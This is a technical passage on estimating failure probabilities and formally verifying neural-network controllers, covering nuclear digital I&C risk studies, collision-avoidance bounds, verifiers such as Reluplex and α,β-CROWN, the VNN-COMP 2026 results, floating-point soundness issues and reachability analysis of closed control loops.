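Nuclear risk analysts need a number for every basic event in their models, so they have to choose one before this dispute is settled. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024) describes an exercise in which six organisations modelled the same fictional boiling-water reactor. They agreed to use a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for each piece of application software and 10⁻⁵ for the operating system. These figures were assumptions for the exercise, and the report warns against using them for real plants.

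They also had to decide how often identical programs fail together. Analysts usually do this with a beta factor, the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes it has in common with identical components. If two channels can each shut down the reactor and each fails with probability 10⁻⁴, both fail with probability 10⁻⁸ when their failures are independent. With a beta factor of 1 they always fail together, so the second channel adds no protection. Most of the six teams used a beta factor of 1 for programs doing the same job. That choice is even easier to justify for two copies of a frozen network that receive the same readings, because whenever one gives a wrong command, the other gives the same one.

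The six estimates of core damage frequency ranged from 6.28 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.78 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. After the Nuclear Energy Agency's task group corrected for known differences in modelling, the estimates agreed to within 1%. This suggests that the arithmetic was sound, but it doesn't support the software figures, because all six teams had been given the same ones. The teams' results differed much more on how much software contributed to a complete loss of the protection system. The contribution was 66 to 70% in three models and less than 4% in another, mainly because that team had used a small beta factor.

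Lowering the assumed software failure probabilities hardly changed the core damage frequency, because pump and valve failures accounted for most of it. Software began to dominate only when one of its failure probabilities reached about 10⁻³. An analyst of such a plant may therefore not need an exact figure, only evidence that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A run of 46,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that claim.

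Other analysts try to estimate the failure probability from how the software was developed. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, assume that software failures come from human errors during development. They estimate the probabilities of these errors with human reliability methods and combine them in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects through conditional probabilities. For one type of processor in a reactor shutdown system with four redundant divisions, they calculated a probability of 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ for an individual failure and 8.494 × 10⁻⁶ for a simultaneous failure in all four divisions. The failure probability of the whole system was 1.27 × 10⁻⁶. Most of this came from control rods failing to drop, and software contributed little.

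*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022), a later report from the same project, cautions that its results are demonstrations based on very limited design information and test data. The approach also fits neural networks badly, because training may leave a spike in the cart's commands near 0.705 without anyone having made a mistake at any step.

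### What operating records leave out

Actual failures in service ought to be better evidence than assumptions. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) searched American records for failures of digital equipment. They found 43 among 1,580 reports of safety-significant events from 2016 to 2023, and 20 of the 43 were related to software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6% of all unexpected shutdowns. A broader industry database had 636 likely digital failures between 1997 and 2023. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, including 31 that involved both.

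Failure rates can't yet be calculated from these counts. That would require dividing the number of failures by hours of operation or by demands, and the databases do not consistently record either, or even how many devices were in use. For 61% of the software-related failures in the broader database, the cause is unknown. Liu and colleagues conclude that the records are good enough for finding out which systems fail and how, but not for routine estimates of reliability. These records draw on decades of conventional digital control, and there will be much less data for a new kind of neural-network controller.

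Failure rates are much easier to estimate for driverless cars, because the company that runs them knows how many miles they have driven. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, has published comparisons in which its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These comparisons describe the whole service, including several kinds of sensors, maps and a large amount of other software, so they provide little evidence about any single component, such as one neural network. But injury crashes are common enough that a large fleet can be compared directly with human drivers, which gives strong evidence of the kind that the sceptics of 1993 thought would rarely be available.

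A fleet can have a low injury rate and still behave dangerously. If several of its cars drove into a freeway lane closed for construction and hit nothing, the injury rate would not include those incidents. The rate is also an average over the miles the cars happened to drive, and very few of those miles include freeway construction closures. If a type of event had never happened in 100 million miles, the test-length formula would put its rate below about one in 22 million miles, with 99% confidence. But that would hold only if the software and the mix of roads had stayed the same, and a company that updates its cars and moves into new cities changes both. If the cars mishandle a certain kind of closure every time but meet it only once in 100 million miles, the average will look excellent until they meet one.

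Such an error would also probably affect more than one car. Unlike a worn brake, which is little evidence about the brakes on other cars, a flaw in shared software affects every car that meets the same conditions. The failures therefore come in clusters, and the formula's assumption that they are independent no longer holds.

### A collision bound for every starting point

Tests and records sample a controller's behaviour. With access to the weights, engineers can instead calculate a probability that covers all the inputs in a given range. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) does this for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The system is an open-source design loosely based on ACAS X, a family of real collision avoidance systems that choose their advice from a very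 large table. Earlier work had shown that neural networks can replace such a table using about a thousandth of the storage.

The networks receive four numbers: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The system is deterministic and has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs and scores all nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

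The randomness in the model comes from the behaviour of the aircraft. Every second, the other aircraft accelerates upwards at one-eighth g, downwards at the same rate, or not at all, each with probability one third. The pilot of the first aircraft responds a second late and, after any advisory to act, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The aim is to calculate the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

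The method first divides the four-dimensional range of inputs into boxes, which Katz and colleagues call cells. For each cell, a verification program finds every advisory the network could issue inside it. If there is more than one, the program splits the cell and tries again, down to a minimum size. This gives large cells where the advice is uniform and small ones where it changes. Checking the corners of a cell first saves time, because two corners with different advisories show that a split is needed. With this shortcut, the division took about 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

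The second stage works out an upper bound B(c) on the collision probability from each cell c. Cells that already count as a near mid-air collision get B = 1. For every other cell,

B(c) = max over possible advisories of [ sum over outcomes i of p(i) × (largest B in any cell that outcome i can reach) ]

Here p(i) is the probability of a particular combination of accelerations. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are three outcomes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the network advises a climb, the worst cells that these outcomes can reach have bounds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, so the weighted sum is 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.020 = 0.033. If it advises no change, the worst cells have bounds of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06, and the weighted sum is 0.038. If the network could issue either advisory somewhere in the cell, the cell's bound is the larger sum, 0.038. A computer repeats this calculation for all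 cells until the bounds converge.

Both worst-case choices raise the bound, so it can be too high but not too low. In a simplified version, with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, the bound 40 seconds before the aircraft came close was initially 1.0, which gives no information because no probability can exceed 1.0. Katz and colleagues split cells further wherever the worst and best reachable cells had very different bounds. This reduced the bound to 0.372, then 0.0305, and finally 0.0268, while the number of cells rose from 340,000 to 12 million.

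For the full problem, the highest bound at 40 seconds was 0.0605, and the computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. This bound applies when the first aircraft is descending at about 100 feet per second and the other is about 660 feet below it, descending more slowly. With both aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. In the cases that Katz and colleagues compared with random simulations, the bounds were higher than the simulated collision rates but close to them.

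The 6% bound on the chance of a near collision applies to an aircraft already in a dangerous encounter, from the worst starting point, with a pilot who often does the opposite of what the system advises, so it isn't a rate per flight. If such encounters occurred once in 10,000 flight hours, the bound would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still thousands of times higher than one in a billion. Nobody can tell from the bound alone how much of it comes from the network, the assumed pilot or the coarseness of the cells.

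The method removes one of the main obstacles to estimating a failure probability. Nobody has to know how often each starting point occurs, because the bound holds for all of them. The verification program also covers every point in a cell, so it could not miss a spike between test points like the faulty cart's. An early run revealed an error in how Katz and colleagues had generated their networks. The method still needs part of the operational profile, namely a list of accelerations and their probabilities. This list is much shorter than a full profile, and aviation specialists can debate it entry by entry. But if real pilots behave worse than the model assumes, the guarantee no longer applies.

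### Stuck actuators and random noise

A machine can also carry out a network's commands incorrectly at random, and Bacci and Parker studied such faults in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their 2020 experiments, each command had a 20% chance of taking effect twice. They trained two networks, each with three hidden layers of 64 units, one to balance a pendulum and the other to balance a pole on a moving cart.

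Katz and colleagues divide the whole input range in advance. Bacci and Parker instead start from a box of initial states and follow it forwards. They cut the box into pieces until the network chooses the same action everywhere in each piece. For each piece they calculate one box that contains all the next states if the action happens once (probability 0.8), and another if it happens twice (probability 0.2). They then repeat the process for the new boxes. This produces a finite tree of possibilities, and standard software finds the highest probability of failure in it. If this bound is too high to be useful, they split the initial box and start again with the pieces.

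For the pendulum, this produced a map of failure bounds for different starting angles and speeds. In part of the map the bound was exactly zero, so even repeated commands could not bring the pendulum down from those starting points within the period studied. For the cart and pole, the bounds were close to zero across large parts of the starting range. However, the period was only seven time steps, whereas training runs had lasted up to 1,000. A controller that is safe for seven steps may fail on the eighth, so these bounds are little guide to long-term operation. Even for this short period, the pendulum analysis took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 abstract states.

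Both methods allow only a handful of random outcomes at each step, but wind and sensor noise can take any value in a continuous range. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, handle the case of a robot whose motion follows linear equations with bell-curve noise. For each pair of cells, they use a solver to check whether any state in the first could lead to the second with probability q or more. If the solver proves that none could, q is an upper bound on the probability of that transition, and they try a smaller value. Multiplying and adding these bounds step by step gives an upper bound on the probability of hitting an obstacle. Each bound assumes the worst state in its cell, so the overestimates accumulate. Sun and colleagues merge some cells and split others to keep the final bound useful.

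The main limit on all this work is the number of cells, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Katz and colleagues therefore expect their method to work for controllers that read a few physical quantities but not for those that read camera images. The network must also be small, because the calculation runs the verification program many times, and such programs work best on small ReLU networks.

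## Proofs about the network on its own

The collision bound for aircraft depended on a neural-network verifier, a program that could list every advisory a network might issue inside a cell. A verifier can also produce evidence that contains no probabilities. An engineer supplies the frozen network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to determine whether f(x) is in Y for every x in X. A resulting proof does not depend on the operational profile.

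Most verifiers search for a counterexample to the specification, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, the specification holds. A verifier that is incomplete or runs out of time may return "unknown".

The value of a proof depends heavily on X. For a controller that reads a few physical quantities, X can be a region that is meaningful to an engineer, such as all encounters in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead. Nobody can write down the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, so for images X is usually a small neighbourhood of one picture. According to Fink and colleagues, most verification algorithms can handle only local properties like this.

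The faulty cart from the earlier sections is a useful test. Let X be the starts in [0.70, 0.71], which include the spike, and let Y be the commands in [-0.5, 0.5]. The fault-free network's commands always stay in Y when the cart starts in [-1, 1].

### Treating each ReLU as on or off

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear. Finding its largest output is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

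For starts in [0.70, 0.71], ReLU(x) is always on and ReLU(-x) is always off. The three fault units, which switch on at 0.702, 0.705 and 0.708, have eight combinations of states between them. Four of these contradict themselves. For example, the second unit cannot be on while the first is off, because x would have to be above 0.705 and below 0.702. The other four each give one linear piece:

| Fault units that are on | Starts | Command | Range of commands |
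|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.700 to 0.702 | -0.5x | -0.351 to -0.350 |
| first | 0.702 to 0.705 | 999.5x - 702 | -0.351 to 2.6475 |
| first and second | 0.705 to 0.708 | 708 - 1000.5x | -0.354 to 2.6475 |
| all three | 0.708 to 0.710 | -0.5x | -0.355 to -0.354 |

The command therefore ranges from -0.355 to about 2.65. The specification is false, and the worst violation occurs at an input of 0.705.

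Two families of software automate this reasoning. One is the satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a logic engine that assigns states to the ReLUs with an arithmetic solver that checks whether any input produces those states. If the arithmetic solver finds that no input turns the first ReLU off and the second on, the logic engine rules out that pair of states whether the third ReLU is on or off.

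Mixed-integer programming puts both states into one set of formulas. Suppose a ReLU has an input z between a negative number l and a positive number h, and let d be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The output y must then satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hd, y ≤ z - l(1 - d)

These constraints force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then search for the largest command. Both approaches are exact for ReLU networks, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Everett describes the solving times as often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size.

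### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. (Guy Katz, who led this work, is not the Sydney Katz who led the work on collision bounds.) Their proof turns a well-known type of logic puzzle into a neural network. The puzzle has variables that are either 0 or 1, and a list of clauses such as "a is 1, or b is 1, or c is 0". The question is whether any choice of values makes every clause true. A single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

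1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - (1 - c))

The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The results for n clauses add up to n only when all the clauses are true. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly, and no known method does that.

The puzzle allows only the values 0 and 1, but the network's inputs could also take values in between, such as 0.5, so the proof needs extra ReLUs to exclude them. The formula Katz and colleagues give for this also accepts 0.5, but it is easy to fix. For x between 0 and 1, x - ReLU(2x - 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes every other value.

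The result concerns the worst case: no method can verify every network quickly unless there is also a fast method for all such logic puzzles. A trained controller was not built to encode a logic puzzle, so it may be much easier to verify than the worst-case network with the same number of ReLUs.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs that starts from trial values and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex repairs ReLUs in the same way. For example, if a ReLU's trial input is 0 but its trial output is 0.5, Reluplex changes one to match the other. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after the same ReLU has needed five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of each ReLU's input, because a ReLU whose input cannot be negative needs no splitting. Splitting on about 10% of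 the ReLUs was often enough to leave all the others with only one possible state.

Katz and colleagues tried the program on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. An early prototype used 45 networks in place of a lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

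In a first comparison on eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered all eight in between 2 and 93 seconds. The optimiser Gurobi answered three. Two of the four SMT solvers answered two each, and the other two answered none. Katz and colleagues then checked ten requirements that an aviation engineer might care about:

| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
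| "Clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| No "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | proofs for all |
| "Strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaches from the left | 1 | proof |
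| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | timeout |
| After "weak left" with a large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample |
| Three further requirements for particular regions | 1 each | proofs |

The first row took about 110 hours of computing. The counterexample to the "weak left" requirement confirmed a disagreement with the original table already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to deal with it.

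The 35 counterexamples in the second row, by contrast, arose from behavior that the developers decided was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. The developers may well have been right, but a requirement offers less protection when engineers drop it after the network fails it than when they settle it beforehand, and a verifier cannot determine which requirements matter.

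### Pushing whole sets through the layers

Bound propagation avoids the on-off combinations. It starts from the range of the inputs and calculates a range for each unit in turn, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. The simplest version uses plain intervals. For the faulty cart and starts in [0.70, 0.71], the terms of the command have these ranges:

- -0.5 ReLU(x) lies in [-0.355, -0.35], and 0.5 ReLU(-x) is 0.
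- 1000 ReLU(x - 0.702) lies in [0, 8].
- -2000 ReLU(x - 0.705) lies in [-10, 0].
- 1000 ReLU(x - 0.708) lies in [0, 2].

Adding the lower ends together and the upper ends together gives a command between -10.355 and 9.65. This range correctly over-approximates the true one but does not settle the question. The upper end combines values that can't occur together, because the first and third fault units reach their maximum only at x = 0.71, while the second is zero only up to x = 0.705. Plain intervals don't account for the fact that all three units receive the same x.

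They can be enough for a better-behaved network. For the fault-free cart and starts in [-1, 1], one pass through the network proves that the command lies in [-0.5, 0.5], because both ReLUs have outputs in [0, 1].

A more careful version keeps x in the formulas by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. On this range, the output of the first fault unit never rises above 0.8(x - 0.70), the line that joins its values at the two ends. The corresponding line for the third unit is 0.2(x - 0.70). The second unit has a negative weight, so an upper limit on the command needs a line below that unit's output. Any line s(x - 0.705) with a slope s between 0 and 1 will do. With s = 0.5, the result is

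u ≤ -0.5x + 800(x - 0.70) - 1000(x - 0.705) + 200(x - 0.70) = 5 - 0.5x

which is at most 4.65. The same approach gives a lower limit of -2.355. These limits are much closer to the true range than the interval limits, although they still do not decide whether the command can exceed 0.5. The choice of slope matters a great deal, since s = 0 or s = 1 would have given an upper limit of about 9.65 again. Good verifiers therefore adjust the slopes automatically to make the limits as tight as possible.

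In a deep network, the verifier substitutes such lines backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain why the last step takes little computation. If the output is at least a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b, and each input has its own range, the verifier finds the smallest value of this expression by taking the lower end of the range for every input with a positive coefficient and the upper end for every input with a negative one. These are simple operations on large tables of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. SMT solvers and mixed-integer programs benefit far less from such hardware.

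The lines fit a ReLU loosely when its input range is wide, so the limits get looser as X grows.

### Splitting only where the bounds are too loose

Branch-and-bound combines fast bounds with case-splitting. The verifier first calculates bounds for all of X and stops if they prove the specification. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing one ReLU as on or off, and calculates new bounds for each part. It drops each part it proves safe and keeps splitting the others until none is left or it finds a counterexample.

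For the faulty cart, splitting on the second fault unit is enough to find the exact range. If that unit is off, x is at most 0.705 and the third unit must also be off. Only the first unit is then undecided, and its upper line is now 0.6(x - 0.70). The command is therefore at most -0.5x + 600(x - 0.70), which reaches 2.6475 at x = 0.705. If the second unit is on, the first must also be on, and the straight-line bounds again give a maximum of 2.6475 at x = 0.705. The lower limit over both halves is -0.355. This takes two cases, whereas enumeration had to consider eight combinations. Running the network at x = 0.705 confirms the counterexample.

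For ReLU networks, the method can be complete, because after enough splits every ReLU has a fixed state and the bounds are exact. This can still take exponential time, but most parts can usually be discarded early. Li and colleagues report that their verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a GPU. According to Fink and colleagues, neither bound propagation nor exact optimisation works alone on deep networks or networks with many inputs, but tools that combine them have verified networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs.

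### What current verifiers can settle

Developers of these tools have held an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing would raise a tool's score on average only if more than about 94% of its guesses were right.

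α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, and PyRAT third with 1,814. Of the 3,373 questions in the main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 and Vibecheck 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

The competition includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time. The three leading tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 questions, whereas Reluplex's proofs of its first requirement had taken more than two and a half hours on average. Newer hardware accounts for part of the gain, but algorithms account for much of it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and calculates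 straight-line bounds but never splits a question into cases, answered only 92 of the 186.

Networks of this size are therefore no longer a serious obstacle for questions about single decisions. Nine tools also answered all 60 questions about a larger controller, which steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers had placed a second network in front of the controller to generate the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The verifier therefore handles only four input numbers instead of every pixel of an image. The proofs cover only images that the second network can produce, and a real camera may deliver others.

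The hardest questions concerned image classifiers. On one set, the best tool answered 38 of 60 (63.3%). The set's designer had picked hard cases, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the full pool of 60,000 from which they came, about 5% timed out. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, since α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions asked about a classifier with 138 million weights. Difficulty usually depends more on the width of the input set and the number of ReLUs that could be either on or off within it.

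Verifiers are programs and can have faults. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, mostly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. Running the network exposes a faulty counterexample, so that kind of error is fairly harmless. A faulty proof is dangerous because it can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

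The competition has two sets of questions to catch this. The first consists of logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks much as in the proof of NP-completeness. The second contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN made its only error on the second set. Vibecheck made no errors on that set but answered fewer questions.

Elsewhere, a wrong proof can be impossible to spot. ACT, which placed tenth overall and had ten wrong results on other questions, reported proofs for all 200 questions about two image networks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of that set had removed most questions with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. The results do not show whether ACT was much better than its competitors there or wrong up to 77 times.

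An engineer can reduce this risk by running several independent verifiers on the same question. A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof step by step, so that a much smaller program can check it. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require it. For now, confidence in a verifier's proofs comes partly from testing the verifier.

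### Rounding errors

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the controller's processor rounds nearly every result. In single precision, a common format with about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. The order of additions also affects the result, because each intermediate result has its own rounding error.

In exact arithmetic, the faulty cart's three fault units cancel for starts from 0.71 to 1. The command is then -0.5x, so a verifier can correctly prove that it stays in [-0.5, 0.5]. But on a processor that works in single precision and adds the terms from left to right, a start of 1 gives a command of -0.50009. If the processor adds the two terms with weight 1000 first, then the term with weight 2000 and then the rest, the command is -0.50006. Both commands are outside the required range.

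Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen with trained image classifiers. They found inputs that the networks misclassified when run in ordinary software, although a complete verifier had declared the networks robust at those inputs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verification method can be sound for the exact network but unsound for the installed one. They also showed that someone can design a network to behave completely differently on particular hardware. This matters most when a controller comes from a supplier the engineer does not trust.

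Rounding can affect the verifier too. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

For a controller from a trusted team, the simplest way to deal with rounding error is a safety margin. If the cart starts at 1, it stays on its track for any command between -3 and 1, so an error of 0.0001 does not matter. The margin only has to be larger than the worst possible rounding error, which engineers can calculate for a small network if they know its weights, number format and order of operations.

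A verifier can also include rounding in its bounds, as Jia and Rinard recommend and as PyRAT does on ordinary processors. But Szász and colleagues point out that bounds on the exact result do not necessarily contain the rounded one, so the verifier has to account for how the installed network computes its sums. On some parallel hardware, the order of additions changes from run to run, so even a frozen network may give slightly different outputs for the same input. Doing the additions in a fixed order on one processor avoids this.

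The engineer can also convert the network to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit and has a known limit on its rounding error. The conversion changes the weights slightly, so the engineer has to verify the converted network rather than the original.

The competition's rules also had to account for rounding. Before 2026, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool could prove a specification while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof.

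### From one decision to the next

A sequence of commands can be unsafe even if each command has a safe margin. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. A network could meet that requirement and still advise strong left and strong right turns in alternate seconds, which would keep the aircraft flying roughly straight towards the other one. They left it to later work to show that following the advisories avoids collisions.

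The faulty cart can also fail after a correct command. From a start of 1.41, the network commands -0.705, as the fault-free network would. This brings the cart to 0.705, where the next command sends it off the track. A proof about the network's commands for starts near 1.41 would not have revealed this failure, because it would have covered neither the plant equation nor the second command.

An engineer can add the plant equation and calculate where the cart may be after each step, as the next section describes. Loose bounds are a bigger problem in this calculation than in a single decision. Everett explains that overestimating the possible commands enlarges the set of possible next states, which in turn widens the range of commands at the following step.

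## Reachability analysis of the whole control loop

Reachability analysis follows a plant through a whole sequence of commands. Its result is the reachable set, which contains every state that the closed loop can get to from a given set of starting states. A program begins with all the permitted starting states and repeats three operations at every time step:

1. It bounds the commands that the network can issue for the states in the current set, using methods like those in the previous section.
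2. It moves the set through the plant equations with those commands, which gives the set for the next time step.
3. It checks whether the new set overlaps the unsafe set.

If no overlap appears in 50 steps, the closed loop is safe for 50 steps from every starting state in the set.

This is enough to catch the faulty cart's failure from starts near 1.41, where the first command is correct. Starts in [1.40, 1.42] lead to [0.70, 0.71], which contains the spike, and then to [0.35, 3.3525], which extends past the end of the track at 2.

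### A false alarm about a safe cart

An overlap proves that the loop is unsafe only if the calculated set is exact. Most programs calculate an over-approximation, and its extra states may be the ones that overlap.

The fault-free cart shows how easily this happens. It starts in [-1, 1], so its command lies in [-0.5, 0.5], and the plant adds the command to the state. A program that stores only these two intervals has to allow for every combination, including a cart at 1 with a command of +0.5, so it calculates that the next state lies in [-1.5, 1.5]. From there the command lies in [-0.75, 0.75], and the state after two steps lies in [-2.25, 2.25]. This set extends past the end of the track, although the real cart is by then within 0.25 of the middle.

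The program no longer tracks which command goes with which state, so it allows for a cart at 1 getting the command +0.5, when the controller always gives it -0.5. If the program keeps the formula u = -0.5x and adds it to x before calculating any range, the next state is 0.5x. That gives the exact ranges, [-0.5, 0.5] after one step and [-0.25, 0.25] after two.

Cutting the starting set into small pieces also helps. For starts in [0.9, 1.0], the command lies in [-0.5, -0.45], so even a program that ignores the link computes that the next state lies in [0.4, 0.55]. With 20 such pieces, the combined set after one step is [-0.55, 0.55], close to the true set. But at the same fineness, a plant with six state variables would need 20⁶, or 64 million, pieces. Practical methods therefore combine some splitting with a set representation that keeps the link.

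### Ways of storing a set

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, use star sets. A star set describes states by the formula

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + ... + αₘvₘ

Here c is a central point, the v's are fixed directions, and the α's are numbers that must satisfy a list of linear constraints. To multiply every state by a table of weights, the program multiplies only c and the v's, and the constraints stay the same. When the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, the program splits the star in two and sets the ReLU's output to zero in the negative part.

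For the cart, x = α with α between -1 and 1. The program splits this star at zero. In both halves the network's output is u = -0.5α, with the same α that describes the state. Adding x and u gives 0.5α, and the false alarm disappears.

For a ReLU network and a plant with linear equations, this calculation is exact. But the number of stars can double at every ReLU, and it keeps growing from one time step to the next. Tran and colleagues therefore offer a faster version that encloses all the stars in one box at the end of each step. This version loses the relationships between state variables at that point, but keeps the relationship between state and command within the step.

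Other ways of storing sets make different compromises between accuracy and effort:

| Representation | What it stores | Where it fits well | Tools that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | a separate range for each variable | very small sets | many, as one step of a larger method |
| Zonotope | a star whose α's each range from -1 to 1, with no other constraints | linear plants | CORA |
| Star set | directions and linear constraints | ReLU networks with linear plants | NNV |
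| Polynomial zonotope | powers and products of the α's | curved sets from nonlinear plants | CORA |
| Taylor model | a polynomial plus an interval for its error | smooth nonlinear plants | Flow*, JuliaReach |

If a plant maps x to (x, x²), initial values in [-1, 1] end up on a parabola. A polynomial zonotope can represent this curve exactly as (α, α²) with α in [-1, 1]. An ordinary zonotope has straight edges, so it can only enclose the curve and includes points the plant can't reach.

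Many networks use smooth S-shaped activation functions instead of ReLUs. These are not polynomials, so a program has to replace each one with a polynomial and add a bound on the error. The usual choice is a Taylor expansion, which matches the function closely at one point. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that reachability analysis needs a polynomial that is accurate across a whole set. Their example is the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [-1, 1], whose Taylor expansion around zero is 1 - 25x² + 625x⁴ - .... At x = 1 the true value is about 0.04, but the x¹⁰ term alone has a magnitude of nearly ten million. A Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times wider than the true range, and adding more terms makes it wider still. Chebyshev polynomials, which spread their error over the whole interval,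 give an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

With this change, Xie and Alanwar proved some closed-loop specifications that the Taylor version had left undecided. The change makes no difference for plants whose equations are already polynomials. In 280 paired runs on two such plants, the two versions returned identical sets.

Developers enter many of these tools in ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition with a category for neural-network controllers. According to Xie and Alanwar, every tool that entered its category for nonlinear plants in the last five years relied on Taylor expansions.

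### Emergency braking

Tran and colleagues tested star sets on a car that must stop behind a stationary vehicle. The state has two variables, distance and speed. A network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 ReLUs, sets the braking force 15 times a second. They trained it by reinforcement learning in the driving simulator CARLA, with penalties for hitting the vehicle and for stopping too far from it. A second network converts the braking force and the speed into an acceleration.

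The link between variables matters for this second network because its inputs must be a force and a speed that occur together. Methods that used boxes or ordinary polyhedra had to combine every possible force with every possible speed, and after two time steps their sets were too large to prove anything. For starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and starting speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second, the exact star method took 831 seconds to calculate 50 steps. The faster version took 104 seconds, and its bounds were almost identical for the first 45 steps.

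The specification required that, at every moment, full braking could still stop the car in time. The proof covers 60 steps, or four seconds. In a simulated run from a similar start, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop and came to rest 1.88 metres from the obstacle. The proof leaves out more than half of the manoeuvre, including the part closest to the obstacle. But it shows that a simple backup system could take over after four seconds and stop the car by braking fully.

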